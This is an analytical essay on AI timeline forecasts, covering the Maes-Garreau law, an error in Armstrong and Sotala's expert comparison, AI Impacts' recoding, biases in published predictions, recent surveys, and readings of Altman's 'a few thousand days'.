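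AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the evidence to an account by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as reported by Kelly. According to Brooks, Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers. She compared the predicted dates with the years in which the speakers would turn seventy, and they matched in every case. Kelly says the data was not kept, so nobody can check the result.

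For 55 of the dated AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the speaker would die. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed AI's arrival within five years of that date. They concluded that the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, doesn't hold for AI.

Whether 22% is low depends on how many predictions would fall near the speaker's death anyway, which a smaller version of the test helps to show. In August 2012 Sotala posted individual results for 37 people, counting each person once and assuming that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were older. Six of the 37 predicted AI within five years of their estimated death. Seven placed it in the equally wide window just before that, 6 to 16 years before death, and four in the window just after, so there is no peak where the law predicts one. The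 predictions range from 41 years before the speaker's estimated death to 184 years after it, and 19 of the 37 people placed AI after their estimated death.

AI Impacts instead used its edited version of the data to calculate the correlation between a speaker's age and the number of years they thought AI would take. If everyone predicted AI for their own eightieth birthday, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.017, or practically zero. The direct counts are probably better evidence, because a few very distant predictions can distort a correlation in a sample this small, but the two results agree.

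The law may still hold for other technologies. AI Impacts points out that the supposed motive is the wish to escape death, which uploading would satisfy much more directly than human-level AI would. For AI, the result is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but people could still be too hopeful in ways unrelated to their age.

### The column that recorded something else

Armstrong said in a 2012 talk that he and Sotala had also assessed the expertise of each person who made a prediction, to separate people who know what they're talking about from "writers and journalists who presumably don't". Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public dataset contains no such assessment.

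The dataset has eight columns about how the speaker arrived at the prediction, including causal models, philosophical arguments, restatements of earlier predictions and "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, Sotala used the "expert authority" label when an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or when a non-expert relied on the judgement of experts. Exactly 62 predictions have this label, which is the number of "experts" in the paper, and the other 33 match the number of "non-experts". Sotala suggested to Grace that predictions with this label must have been counted as the experts' predictions, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

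The paper lists "expert authority" as one method of predicting a date, alongside causal models and philosophical arguments. An expert who builds a model uses a different method but is still an expert.

The label describes the statement, not the person, so five people are in both groups: Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each had appealed to authority in one entry and used a different method in another. Grace points out that similar predictions from the two groups are not very surprising when some of the same people are in both. But these repeated entries make up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they don't explain the whole result.

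Some people who appear only once are also classified oddly. The dataset counts the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the Life journalist who wrote about Shakey, as an expert. Grace found about ten of the 95 entries obviously doubtful in this way, and another thirty doubtful for other reasons. She hadn't checked everyone's background carefully.

Mislabelling of this kind makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 40% of real experts and 20% of everyone else predict AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and that a fifth of the people in each group are mislabelled and belong in the other. The prediction will then appear in 36% of the expert group and 24% of the non-expert group. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, which is hard to distinguish from chance in samples of 62 and 33.

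### What falls and what stands

The claim that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts is no longer supported, but that doesn't mean the two groups differ. Nobody had tested whether they do, and Grace said that AI Impacts didn't have time to repeat the analysis with proper labels. She published anyway so that people would stop relying on the result. The best substitute she had was AI Impacts' own sorting of speakers by field, in which the groups looked fairly different to her.

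Armstrong and Sotala's actual comparison showed, by accident, that predictions resting on expert authority look much like predictions that don't. Grace doubted that this means much, since whether a person mentions reasons on a given day may be close to random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he brings up computer hardware.

The other results don't depend on the column that separates experts from non-experts. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. The wide spread of dates, the fifteen failed predictions and the test of the Maes-Garreau law don't depend on the column either.

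The theoretical half of Armstrong and Sotala's paper does not depend on the dataset. It uses the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions under which experts perform well. Experts do best when they face the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the first AGI faces a unique event and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", work that gets done if enough people put in the hours, from "insight", an idea that nobody has had yet. Chip designers could predict faster computers because making them was mostly grind. Many people then predicted AI for the year when computers would match the brain's computing power, without showing that no new insight was needed.

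These are reasons to distrust confident dates from anyone, and Armstrong concluded that people should be less certain. When a listener in 2012 asked whether this meant expecting AGI later, he said the uncertainty should grow in both directions. His own 80% range was something like 5 to 100 years.

### Citations in 2025 and 2026

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is still cited without Grace's correction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind write that expert predictions "contradict each other and are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". They cite Armstrong and Sotala for this and don't mention the error, which Grace had pointed out nine years earlier. They also describe the database as covering predictions made before 2015, although the collection dates from 2012. *How We're Predicting AI* circulates under both years. An online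 bibliography lists it as 2015, with the 2012 abstract unchanged, including the sentence about experts.

The mistake does little damage to their argument. They cite the paper to support caution about any particular timeline, and the disagreement among the predictions supports that well enough. The mistake would matter much more to someone who cited the paper to argue that an AI researcher's forecast deserves no more attention than a columnist's.

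Sarma and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2026 RAND report because they cite only the pattern of predicting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. They call this "moving horizon" bias and warn that the pattern comes from a limited dataset. But they list it among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and say that forecasters place AGI at this distance "regardless of when asked". Most people in the MIRI collection had chosen to publish a prediction rather than answering a survey, which brings its own selection bias.

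### Is AI always twenty years away?

The usual explanation for the pattern is that a prediction of about twenty years makes the speaker's work sound important now, and the speaker will have retired by the time it fails. Armstrong thought some kind of bias was likely. He argued in August 2012 that it would be extraordinary if well-informed modern experts had arrived at the same spread of dates as their mistaken predecessors.

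A person can honestly say "AGI is twenty years away" for decades without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks AGI depends on a discovery that has the same chance, about 3.4%, of happening each year. That gives a 50% chance of AGI within twenty years, so her median is twenty years away. If the discovery hasn't happened a year later, her median is still twenty years away. If she repeated this from 1950 to 2012, she would have been only somewhat unlucky, because her assumptions implied a 12% chance of no AGI in that time.

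She can't know that the 3.4% is right, and each year without AGI is a reason to lower it. A second forecaster, starting in 1956, might give even odds to the problem being easy, with a 50% chance of a solution every ten years, or hard, with the same chance every hundred years. Her median at the start is 26 years away. After twenty years without AGI, she should think the hard version much more likely, and her median is 64 years from then. After fifty years, it is 94 years from then.

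A forecaster who learns only from the passing of time should keep giving longer estimates. If she still predicts that AGI is twenty years away after half a century, she needs evidence of progress to offset the wait. Computers did become enormously faster over the period, but we can't tell from a histogram of predictions whether that was enough, because the answer depends on facts about AI research.

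It is also doubtful how constant the distance was. In the edited dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead, so later speakers gave slightly longer estimates at most. This is weak evidence for a fixed horizon, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 don't fit a fixed horizon very well, since all six were shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Michie's 1972 survey had a longer median, fifty years, and MIRI considers his sample more representative than those of other surveys.

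If most of the statements come from one short period, a habit of predicting AI about twenty years ahead looks the same as a preference for a particular date. The median year in Armstrong's coding is 2030, and anyone who named that year between 2005 and 2012 was predicting AI 18 to 25 years ahead, within the range of the supposed bias. A reader discussing *How We're Predicting AI* online in November 2012 similarly suggested that experts might be starting to agree on a date, and that the cluster at about twenty years had appeared because so many of them had written about the subject recently. Another participant, apparently Armstrong, replied that the speakers rarely cited each other and that he saw no sign of a consensus. Only later predictions can distinguish the two explanations. Experts who had settled on 2030 should have been predicting AI within four years by 2026, whereas a habit of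 predicting it twenty years ahead should have kept the answer at twenty.

The coding may also have added to the cluster. Armstrong's midpoint rule turned every "within forty years" that he read as a range into a prediction of twenty years, and it placed anything from "within 32 years" to "within 50 years" between 16 and 25 years. Finding out how many entries joined the cluster this way would require a recount of the original sentences.

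What people choose to publish can also bias the collection. A commenter on Armstrong's first write-up remarked that a prediction of 75 years is boring and a prediction of tomorrow destroys the speaker's credibility. If editors and speakers both prefer the dates in between, published predictions will cluster there even if private opinions are spread evenly. This bias would be little evidence of how well any one speaker was thinking.

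More recent forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven. Neither figure fits the rule that forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. This doesn't prove that the people in the MIRI collection didn't follow that rule, because Metaculus forecasters are a different group and their question has its own definition of AGI.

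## The AI Impacts recoding of the same statements

Armstrong wanted other people to code his statements independently, and AI Impacts did so. Its researchers first changed which statements the MIRI collection contained, then converted them into years using their own method. This lets us see how much a collection's typical date depends on who is in it and how much on the coding.

### From 95 entries to 65

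AI Impacts deleted entries of five kinds:

- summaries of whole surveys that stood in the table as one prediction
- second copies of a prediction, taken from a different source
- predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart
- data that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, where the bias was past correcting
- statements that didn't seem to be about general AI

The collection shrank by thirty entries, but the researchers also added predictions they knew of, so they must have deleted more than thirty. They say they may have removed some others for similar reasons. They kept editing afterwards, so the current spreadsheet may not match the published figures exactly.

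The ten-year rule stops people who made many statements from dominating the data, but it also discards changes of mind. It would keep I. J. Good's statements of 1959 and 1970 and drop the two in between, his guess of 1978 and his more cautious "within the twentieth century".

In Armstrong's coding, the median year was 2030 both before and after the changes, which shrank the collection by almost a third. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few extreme predictions dominate the mean. In a collection of 65, changing one prediction from 2040 to 3000 raises the mean by almost 15 years.

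### Limits instead of best guesses

Armstrong gave every statement one "median" year. AI Impacts gave each one a minimum probable year (minPY), a maximum improbable year (maxIY), or both. According to the statement, AI is more likely than not from the minPY onward, and less likely than not until the maxIY. The table applies both methods to three sentences, all spoken in 2010.

| Sentence | Armstrong's rules | minPY | maxIY |
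|---|---|---|---|
| "We will have AI within 100 years" | 2060 if he reads it as a range, 2110 if as an end-date | 2110 | none |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | no rule fits: 2080, or no entry | none | 2080 |

Both methods give the same result for the 2045 prediction, where the speaker named a date and meant it. They give different results for statements that only rule something out, because Armstrong tried to guess what the speaker believed, while AI Impacts recorded what the speaker had committed to.

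Armstrong's guess can be badly wrong. If he takes "within 100 years" as a range, he codes the prediction as 2060, even though the speaker said nothing about the middle of the century.

However, the date a statement commits someone to can be very far from the date she believes. A person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even if she expects it in 2040. Anyone who reads the spreadsheet without her original statement will take her for an extreme sceptic.

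With AI Impacts' coding, the median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. Both means are 2067, compared with 2046 for the same edited collection in Armstrong's coding. So changing the coding method moved the median by three to seven years and the mean by 21. Removing and adding entries had left the median unchanged and moved the mean by six years.

A consistent person's median date for AI can't be earlier than her maxIY or later than her minPY. But many statements have only one of the two years, so the columns contain partly different people, and the rangefrom 2033 to 2037 may not contain the date when the speakers, as a group, thought AI would become more likely than not. Suppose one speaker says "about 2045", and two sceptics who think AI is impossible say "not by 2029" and "not by 2030" because a journalist asked about those years. The median maxIY is 2030, although most of the speakers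 think AI will never arrive. Sceptics who argue about near dates make this median earlier.

### Reverse predictions

The early MIRI collection recorded Ray Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor about the Turing test as a prediction of human-level AI by 2029, but left out Kapor's side. This may be because a dataset with a single column for "predicted year" has no obvious place for a reverse prediction, a statement that AGI will not exist by a given date. In AI Impacts' coding, the bet contributes a minPY of 2029 for Kurzweil and a maxIY of 2029 for Kapor.

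The same collection contained several estimates of exactly seventy years. According to AI Impacts, these came from a group of people who apparently chose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers entered everyone who chose "within 70 years" as a prediction of seventy years and ignored the rest.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 expect AI within 30 years, 30 expect it in 30 to 70 years, and 30 expect it later or never. If a questioner asks them whether AI will arrive within 70 years, and only those who say yes are counted, the collection gains 70 predictions of "70 years". If the questioner asks about 30 years instead, the collection gains 40 predictions of "30 years". The typical prediction is then 40 years earlier only because the questioner picked a different number.

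Recording both sides solves most of the problem. For the seventy-year question, 70 people then have a minPY of seventy years and 30 have a maxIY of seventy years, which correctly shows that 70% expected AI within that time. The medians of the two columns would still both be seventy years, so the shares are more informative than the medians here. AI Impacts says its own version "at least partially" fixes the problem.

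### AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others

Armstrong and Sotala used the wrong column when they compared experts with non-experts, so AI Impacts' sorting of the speakers by field is the better evidence on whether different groups expect different dates. For statements made since 2000, the median minPY was as follows.

| Speakers | Number | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
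| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AGI researchers, who work specifically on general intelligence, named dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. For almost any year this century, the share of AGI researchers who predicted AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher. In a group of 13, 20 points is between two and three people. With groups of 13 and 16, chance alone typically produces a gap nearly that large at any one date. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier in the period.

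The figure for "others" is even less reliable. AI Impacts gives it as 2101 in the table of medians but as 2062 in a comparison with surveys on the same page, and doesn't explain the difference. In a group of six, one entry could easily account for it. If the third-earliest prediction were 2062 and the fourth 2140, the median would be halfway between them, at 2101. Removing any one of the three latest predictions would lower it to 2062.

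Before 2000 the order is different. Seven AI researchers had a median prediction of 1988, eight futurists 2031 and three others 2036, and the collection has no AGI researchers from that period. Most of the AI researchers made their predictions very early, in the time of Simon and Minsky, and people in every period tended to predict AI a similar number of years ahead, so the earlier median doesn't mean that AI researchers were more optimistic than the other groups.

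### Do optimists become experts?

If AGI researchers expect AI sooner than other people do, they may know something others don't, or they may have become AGI researchers because they expected AI soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the difference. A person's view about timelines depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on things like her general optimism and her understanding of the history of technology. People who start out optimistic are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI.

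In a hypothetical group of 100 students who know nothing about AI yet, half expect it in thirty years and half in eighty. If 30% of the first half and 10% of the second half become AI researchers, the field gets 15 people who expect AI in thirty years and 5 who expect it in eighty. The field's median prediction is then thirty years, even though nobody has learned anything about AI yet. Of the 80 students who chose other careers, 35 (44%) expect AI in thirty years, which is close to the original 50%. Among the researchers the share is 75%, so selection has shifted the smaller group much further from the original mix. AI Impacts therefore thinks most of the bias is in the researchers' predictions, though it grants that everyone else should be slightly too pessimistic.

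A biased group distorts a collection only if it also contributes more statements than other groups, which is the case here. AGI and other AI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half at AGI researchers in particular.

AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias. The gap is two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and "another several decades" between AI researchers and everyone else. The second gap depends entirely on the last group's doubtful median of 2101. If that median is 2062 instead, the gap shrinks to 11 years.

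Expertise remains a serious rival explanation, as AI Impacts itself says, because real knowledge could produce the same pattern. The futurists gave even earlier dates than the AGI researchers, though they didn't do the same technical work. That looks more like optimism than knowledge, but six futurists are too few to settle the matter.

Newer evidence suggests that the bias amounts to less than decades, at least among prominent people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant. If optimism drew people into AI research, the computer scientists should have expected much faster progress than the economists. However, the forecasts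 were about things like electricity use and mathematics tests, not the date of AGI, and an economist who agrees to answer monthly questions about AI may not be typical of economists.

### Three circles of acquaintances

The speakers in the collection are also less varied than the four categories suggest. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 entries came from three groups. Five were forecasts made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or were in regular contact with people who did. The other 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012.

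The three circles add up to 46 entries, or 71% of 65. Muehlhauser counts another 29 entries as "other", which would make 75 altogether, so the 29 should apparently be 19.

Kruel's interviewees were a mixed group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and the historian Richard Carrier. But he asked them all more or less the same questions within two years, so the result is close to a survey. AI Impacts had deleted surveys that each took up one row of the table, but it kept Kruel's interviews, which took up 23 rows and may account for more than half of the 41 statements since 2000. If his questions biased the answers towards early or late dates, that bias affects a large part of the collection.

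How the compilers searched probably explains much of this. They were contractors working with MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder, had been very active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that most of the 65 forecasts were just the ones these compilers could easily find. Compilers who spent their time among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

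It's also hard to know how many independent opinions the collection contains. Eighteen futurists who had been discussing the singularity with each other for years did not form their opinions independently. If a few of them persuaded the rest, the collection counts the same argument many times.

### Why early dates reach print

Even a compiler with no personal ties to the field can only collect public statements. AI Impacts thinks this favours early dates, and calls the effect publication bias. One cause is that people prefer to state beliefs they think others don't share. AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe that it works. This preference should favour very late predictions as well as very early ones, since both are surprising. What counts as surprising also depends on what the audience already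 thinks, so if most readers come to expect AGI within a few years, a forecast of fifty years will be more surprising than an early one.

Urgency, by contrast, only favours early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a reason to write a book about its effects on society, and publishers have a reason to print it. Someone who expects it in a hundred years has much less to worry about and will probably write about something else.

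A compiler can overlook a reverse prediction, as with Kapor, and that is easy to correct. But often nobody makes the prediction, as in the thought experiment about books on 2050, whose authors don't mention AI because they expect it later. More careful coding can't correct for this. The last cause on AI Impacts' list is the selection of optimists into the field.

Surveys should suffer less from most of these biases. People usually decide whether to take part before they have seen the questions. Answering also takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so surveys attract people who have no message to spread. The exception is the bias from optimists choosing to enter the field. If only optimists become AI researchers, even a perfect survey of AI researchers will be too optimistic, so comparing AI researchers' statements with surveys of their colleagues can't reveal this bias, however large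 it is.

### Statements against surveys

To estimate the other biases, AI Impacts worked out roughly what kind of people had answered each of six surveys, then compared each survey's median with the median minPY of similar people in the MIRI collection. For Kruel's survey, it compared AI researchers and AGI researchers separately, which makes seven comparisons. For surveys with mixed participants, it compared the median with a range.

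| Survey | Participants | Statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers, others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein | Others, futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers, others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
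| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concludes on this page that surveys give later dates, by "on the order of a decade". On its page about publication biases, it puts the difference at "less than a decade". On a third page, it says surveys give dates "roughly a decade" later, with a range of zero to two decades, and then puts the bias at probably under ten years. All three pages make the same rough comparison.

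The comparison is too weak to choose between them. An "in range" result is easy to get when the range is about thirty years wide, as it is for FHI and Klein. The four exact differences average just under ten years, but that average depends on the Bainbridge survey, which in turn depends on the doubtful median for "others". If we use 2101 instead of 2062, the Bainbridge survey comes out 16 years earlier than the statements, and the four differences average exactly zero.

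Two of the seven comparisons also use some of the same answers on both sides, because AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews both as statements and as a survey. This overlap makes any real gap look smaller. Survey respondents often gave their actual median year, whereas a minPY from a public statement may only be a late year that the speaker happened to be discussing. The speakers' real medians are probably earlier, which would make the gap larger.

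Armstrong and Sotala had also found that surveys give later dates, but their survey data all came from Michie's survey in the early 1970s, while most of their statements were from recent decades. AI Impacts objects that the two groups' circumstances differed too much for the result to be strong evidence about surveys in general. It adds that very early statements tended to be more optimistic, so a comparison with statements from Michie's time would have found a larger gap, though based on only a handful of people.

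There are good theoretical reasons to expect public statements to give early dates, and the data weakly support this. But seven rows are too few to justify shifting the dates by exactly ten years.

### The surveys of 2024 to 2026

All of these statements predate the present generation of AI, so we need newer surveys to find out whether the gap still exists. In September 2026, AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures here are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

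The researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results came out. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in the first round in 2016. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Their 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 56 years later, in 2098, so the unexplained gap between the two questions remains.

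AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after people invited by mistake were removed. Staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. If they expect HLMI sooner than university researchers do, the forecast for the whole field would be somewhat earlier than 2042.

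The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, asked its members about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For superforecasters, the chance of agreement before 2100 is also 80%, and the 50% date is 2047.

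Quoting 2050 without the "if" makes the panel sound more confident than it is. An 80% chance overall and a 50% chance by 2050 on that condition give an unconditional chance of 40% by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the two published points. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions.

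The question is also about what the panel will say. A member who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will argue until 2040 about whether it has arrived should answer 2040. The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the correction: the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario. These are different claims. If every member were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but nobody would have given a probability for rapid progress itself.

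HLMI and the panel's AGI are also different events. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, which should make it harder to reach. But HLMI only has to be feasible, at least in the 2023 wording of the AI Impacts question that Grace and colleagues published, where respondents are told to ignore adoption. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to recognise it. The panel's date is later even though its definition is less demanding on physical work and cost. The extra conditions could explain this, or the panel may expect slower progress.

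Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. These dates are 13 to 16 years earlier than the HLMI date and more than twenty years earlier than the panel's 2050. Public statements therefore still give earlier dates than surveys, and the gap is larger than the decade AI Impacts found.

But most of that difference can't be attributed to publication bias. AI Impacts at least tried to compare AGI researchers with other AGI researchers. The heads of a few companies are not a sample of the people who publish at conferences, they see unreleased systems that most researchers don't, and they have products to sell. A proper test would find researchers who published at those six venues in 2023 and spoke publicly in late 2024 about when something like HLMI would arrive, then compare their dates with 2042.

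It would also have to deal with the wording of the survey. In the 2023 round, the two forms of the question produced even-odds dates 17 years apart, a larger difference than the publication bias AI Impacts was trying to measure. The published date also depends on the judgement of the people who run the survey. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The date for the 2022 round, for example, is 2060 in Grace and colleagues' paper and 2059 in Portfolio's report of the new one.

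A survey with a looser definition and a smaller sample can produce dates about as early as those company leaders give. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

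## "A few thousand days" and other statements without a date or a probability

Survey respondents have to give a year or a percentage, but essay writers don't. One of the most quoted sentences about the future of AI includes neither. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he put on his personal site on 23 September 2024, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that it is "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". In the same sentence he added that "it may take longer", but that he was confident of reaching it.

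Altman is sure that superintelligence will come, and he thinks it might come within a few thousand days. He doesn't say how likely the early date is or define superintelligence, and he never mentions AGI. The essay's other dates are just as vague. It says AI assistants will "soon" handle tasks such as coordinating medical care, and AI that speeds up science across the board will come "at some point further down the road".

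### Counting the days

Counted from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032, 4,000 in September 2035 and 5,000 in June 2038. Morris (2024) did the calculation for 2,000 and 5,000 days in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* and called the phrase "pretty open-ended". The news site OODA Loop wrote "within the next decade", which rules out 4,000 days or more. Futurism, which was critical of the essay, translated the phrase as "an indeterminate number of years".

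A Japanese blogger interpreted "a few thousand days" as 5,000 days, or 14 years, in a post called *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)* (2024). The machine translation in the post renders "a few thousand" as 数千, which can equally mean "several thousand", and this may be why the blogger chose 5,000. The post reproduces the whole essay, including its hedges, but the rest of the post's title is an unhedged claim that superintelligence will become reality in a few thousand days.

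Compilers who list a date for each prediction have to convert vague phrases into years, and they don't always choose the same year. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), an online table, lists Altman's prediction that AGI is "a few thousand days away" with a deadline of about 2032. A note in the table equates the phrase with roughly eight years, so the compilers must have taken "a few" to mean three. The May 2025 edition of Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, a list published by the research firm AIMultiple, cites the same phrase but gives the date as "by 2035", which is closer to four thousand days. On the website Aigazine, Smith uses Altman's sentence as evidence that leading figures are starting to agree on 2035 as the year of AGI.

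All three entries omit "it may take longer". The first two also omit "possible", though Smith kept a "could". The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap* included both the date and the hedge in a single sentence, which ends "though he admits it may take longer". TechSpot wrote that Altman believes superintelligence "will arrive sooner than expected", then quoted the sentence, in which he doesn't quite say that.

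### From superintelligence to AGI

Inhumain and Dilmegani also changed the event. Altman wrote about superintelligence, but Inhumain lists AGI, and Dilmegani lists a singularity, which he treats as another name for AGI. Superintelligence surpasses AGI, as OODA Loop explains, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible by 2032 must think AGI is possible by then or earlier. Writing "AGI" next to 2032 makes Altman seem to expect AGI later than he did, while dropping "possible" makes him seem more certain than he was, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

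The swap can also create changes of mind that never happened. Inhumain has another row for Altman, from November 2023, in which AGI could arrive by 2025. Together, the two rows make it look as if he pushed AGI back by seven years in ten months. In AIMultiple's list, the change runs in the opposite direction. By November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* had replaced the 2035 entry with Altman's newer statement that OpenAI will have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Between the editions, his date appears to move nine years earlier, although the first statement was about superintelligence.

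The compilers may still be right. The Verge reported that what OpenAI's leaders used to call AGI "now seems to be called 'superintelligence'". If so, Altman's essay may be about the same event as his earlier statements on AGI, in which case the seven-year delay is real. Nobody can check this, because the essay gives no definition.

### What people mean by "possible"

Most of the arithmetic about Altman's sentence concerns "a few", but "possible" allows a much wider range of readings. The classic work on such words began with a misunderstanding at the CIA, which Sherman Kent describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, an intelligence estimate from the office he helped to run called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to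 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the planners, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. One had been thinking of about 20%, another of 80%, and the rest were in between. They had all worked on the same text and agreed on it without noticing that they disagreed about its main point. (The story itself has changed in the retelling. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, quotes a 2018 version from the Harvard Business Review in which Kent is the one who is puzzled by the phrase and has to interpret it.)

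Kent proposed five grades of likelihood, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points: "almost certain" for 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. He left "possible" off the scale, reserving it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and he did not want writers to strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct". He would presumably have objected to "(!)" as well.

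Kent accepted "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms of "possible", but noticed that "could" can also describe ability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they are able to. Similarly, "we could have AGI by 2030" may be a forecast, or a claim about what engineers could do if somebody funded the work. He also knew that many people use "possible" for a low chance, "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent".

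Kent's colleague Wark tested how far people agreed on what such expressions mean. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which followed Kent's article in the same journal, reports the survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions, and for each they marked a chance of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, or said that no number fitted. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers were within ten percentage points of the most common one. The table shows some of the analysts' results.

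| Expression | Most common answer | Share of answers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

People agreed quite well on "probably" and "likely". For "possibly", the answers ranged from about 10% to 80%, and the 50% in the table is doubtful because Wark recorded the middle of any range a respondent marked. He mentions that Kent's range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would have been recorded as 50%. Some of the respondents counted in the table's figure may have meant even odds, and others may have meant that they couldn't say.

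The survey also included words for quantities. The most common answer for "few" was two to four, although 28% of respondents thought the word had no measurable meaning. If "few" means two to four, "a few thousand days" ends between March 2030 and September 2035, and Inhumain's three thousand and Dilmegani's four thousand both fit.

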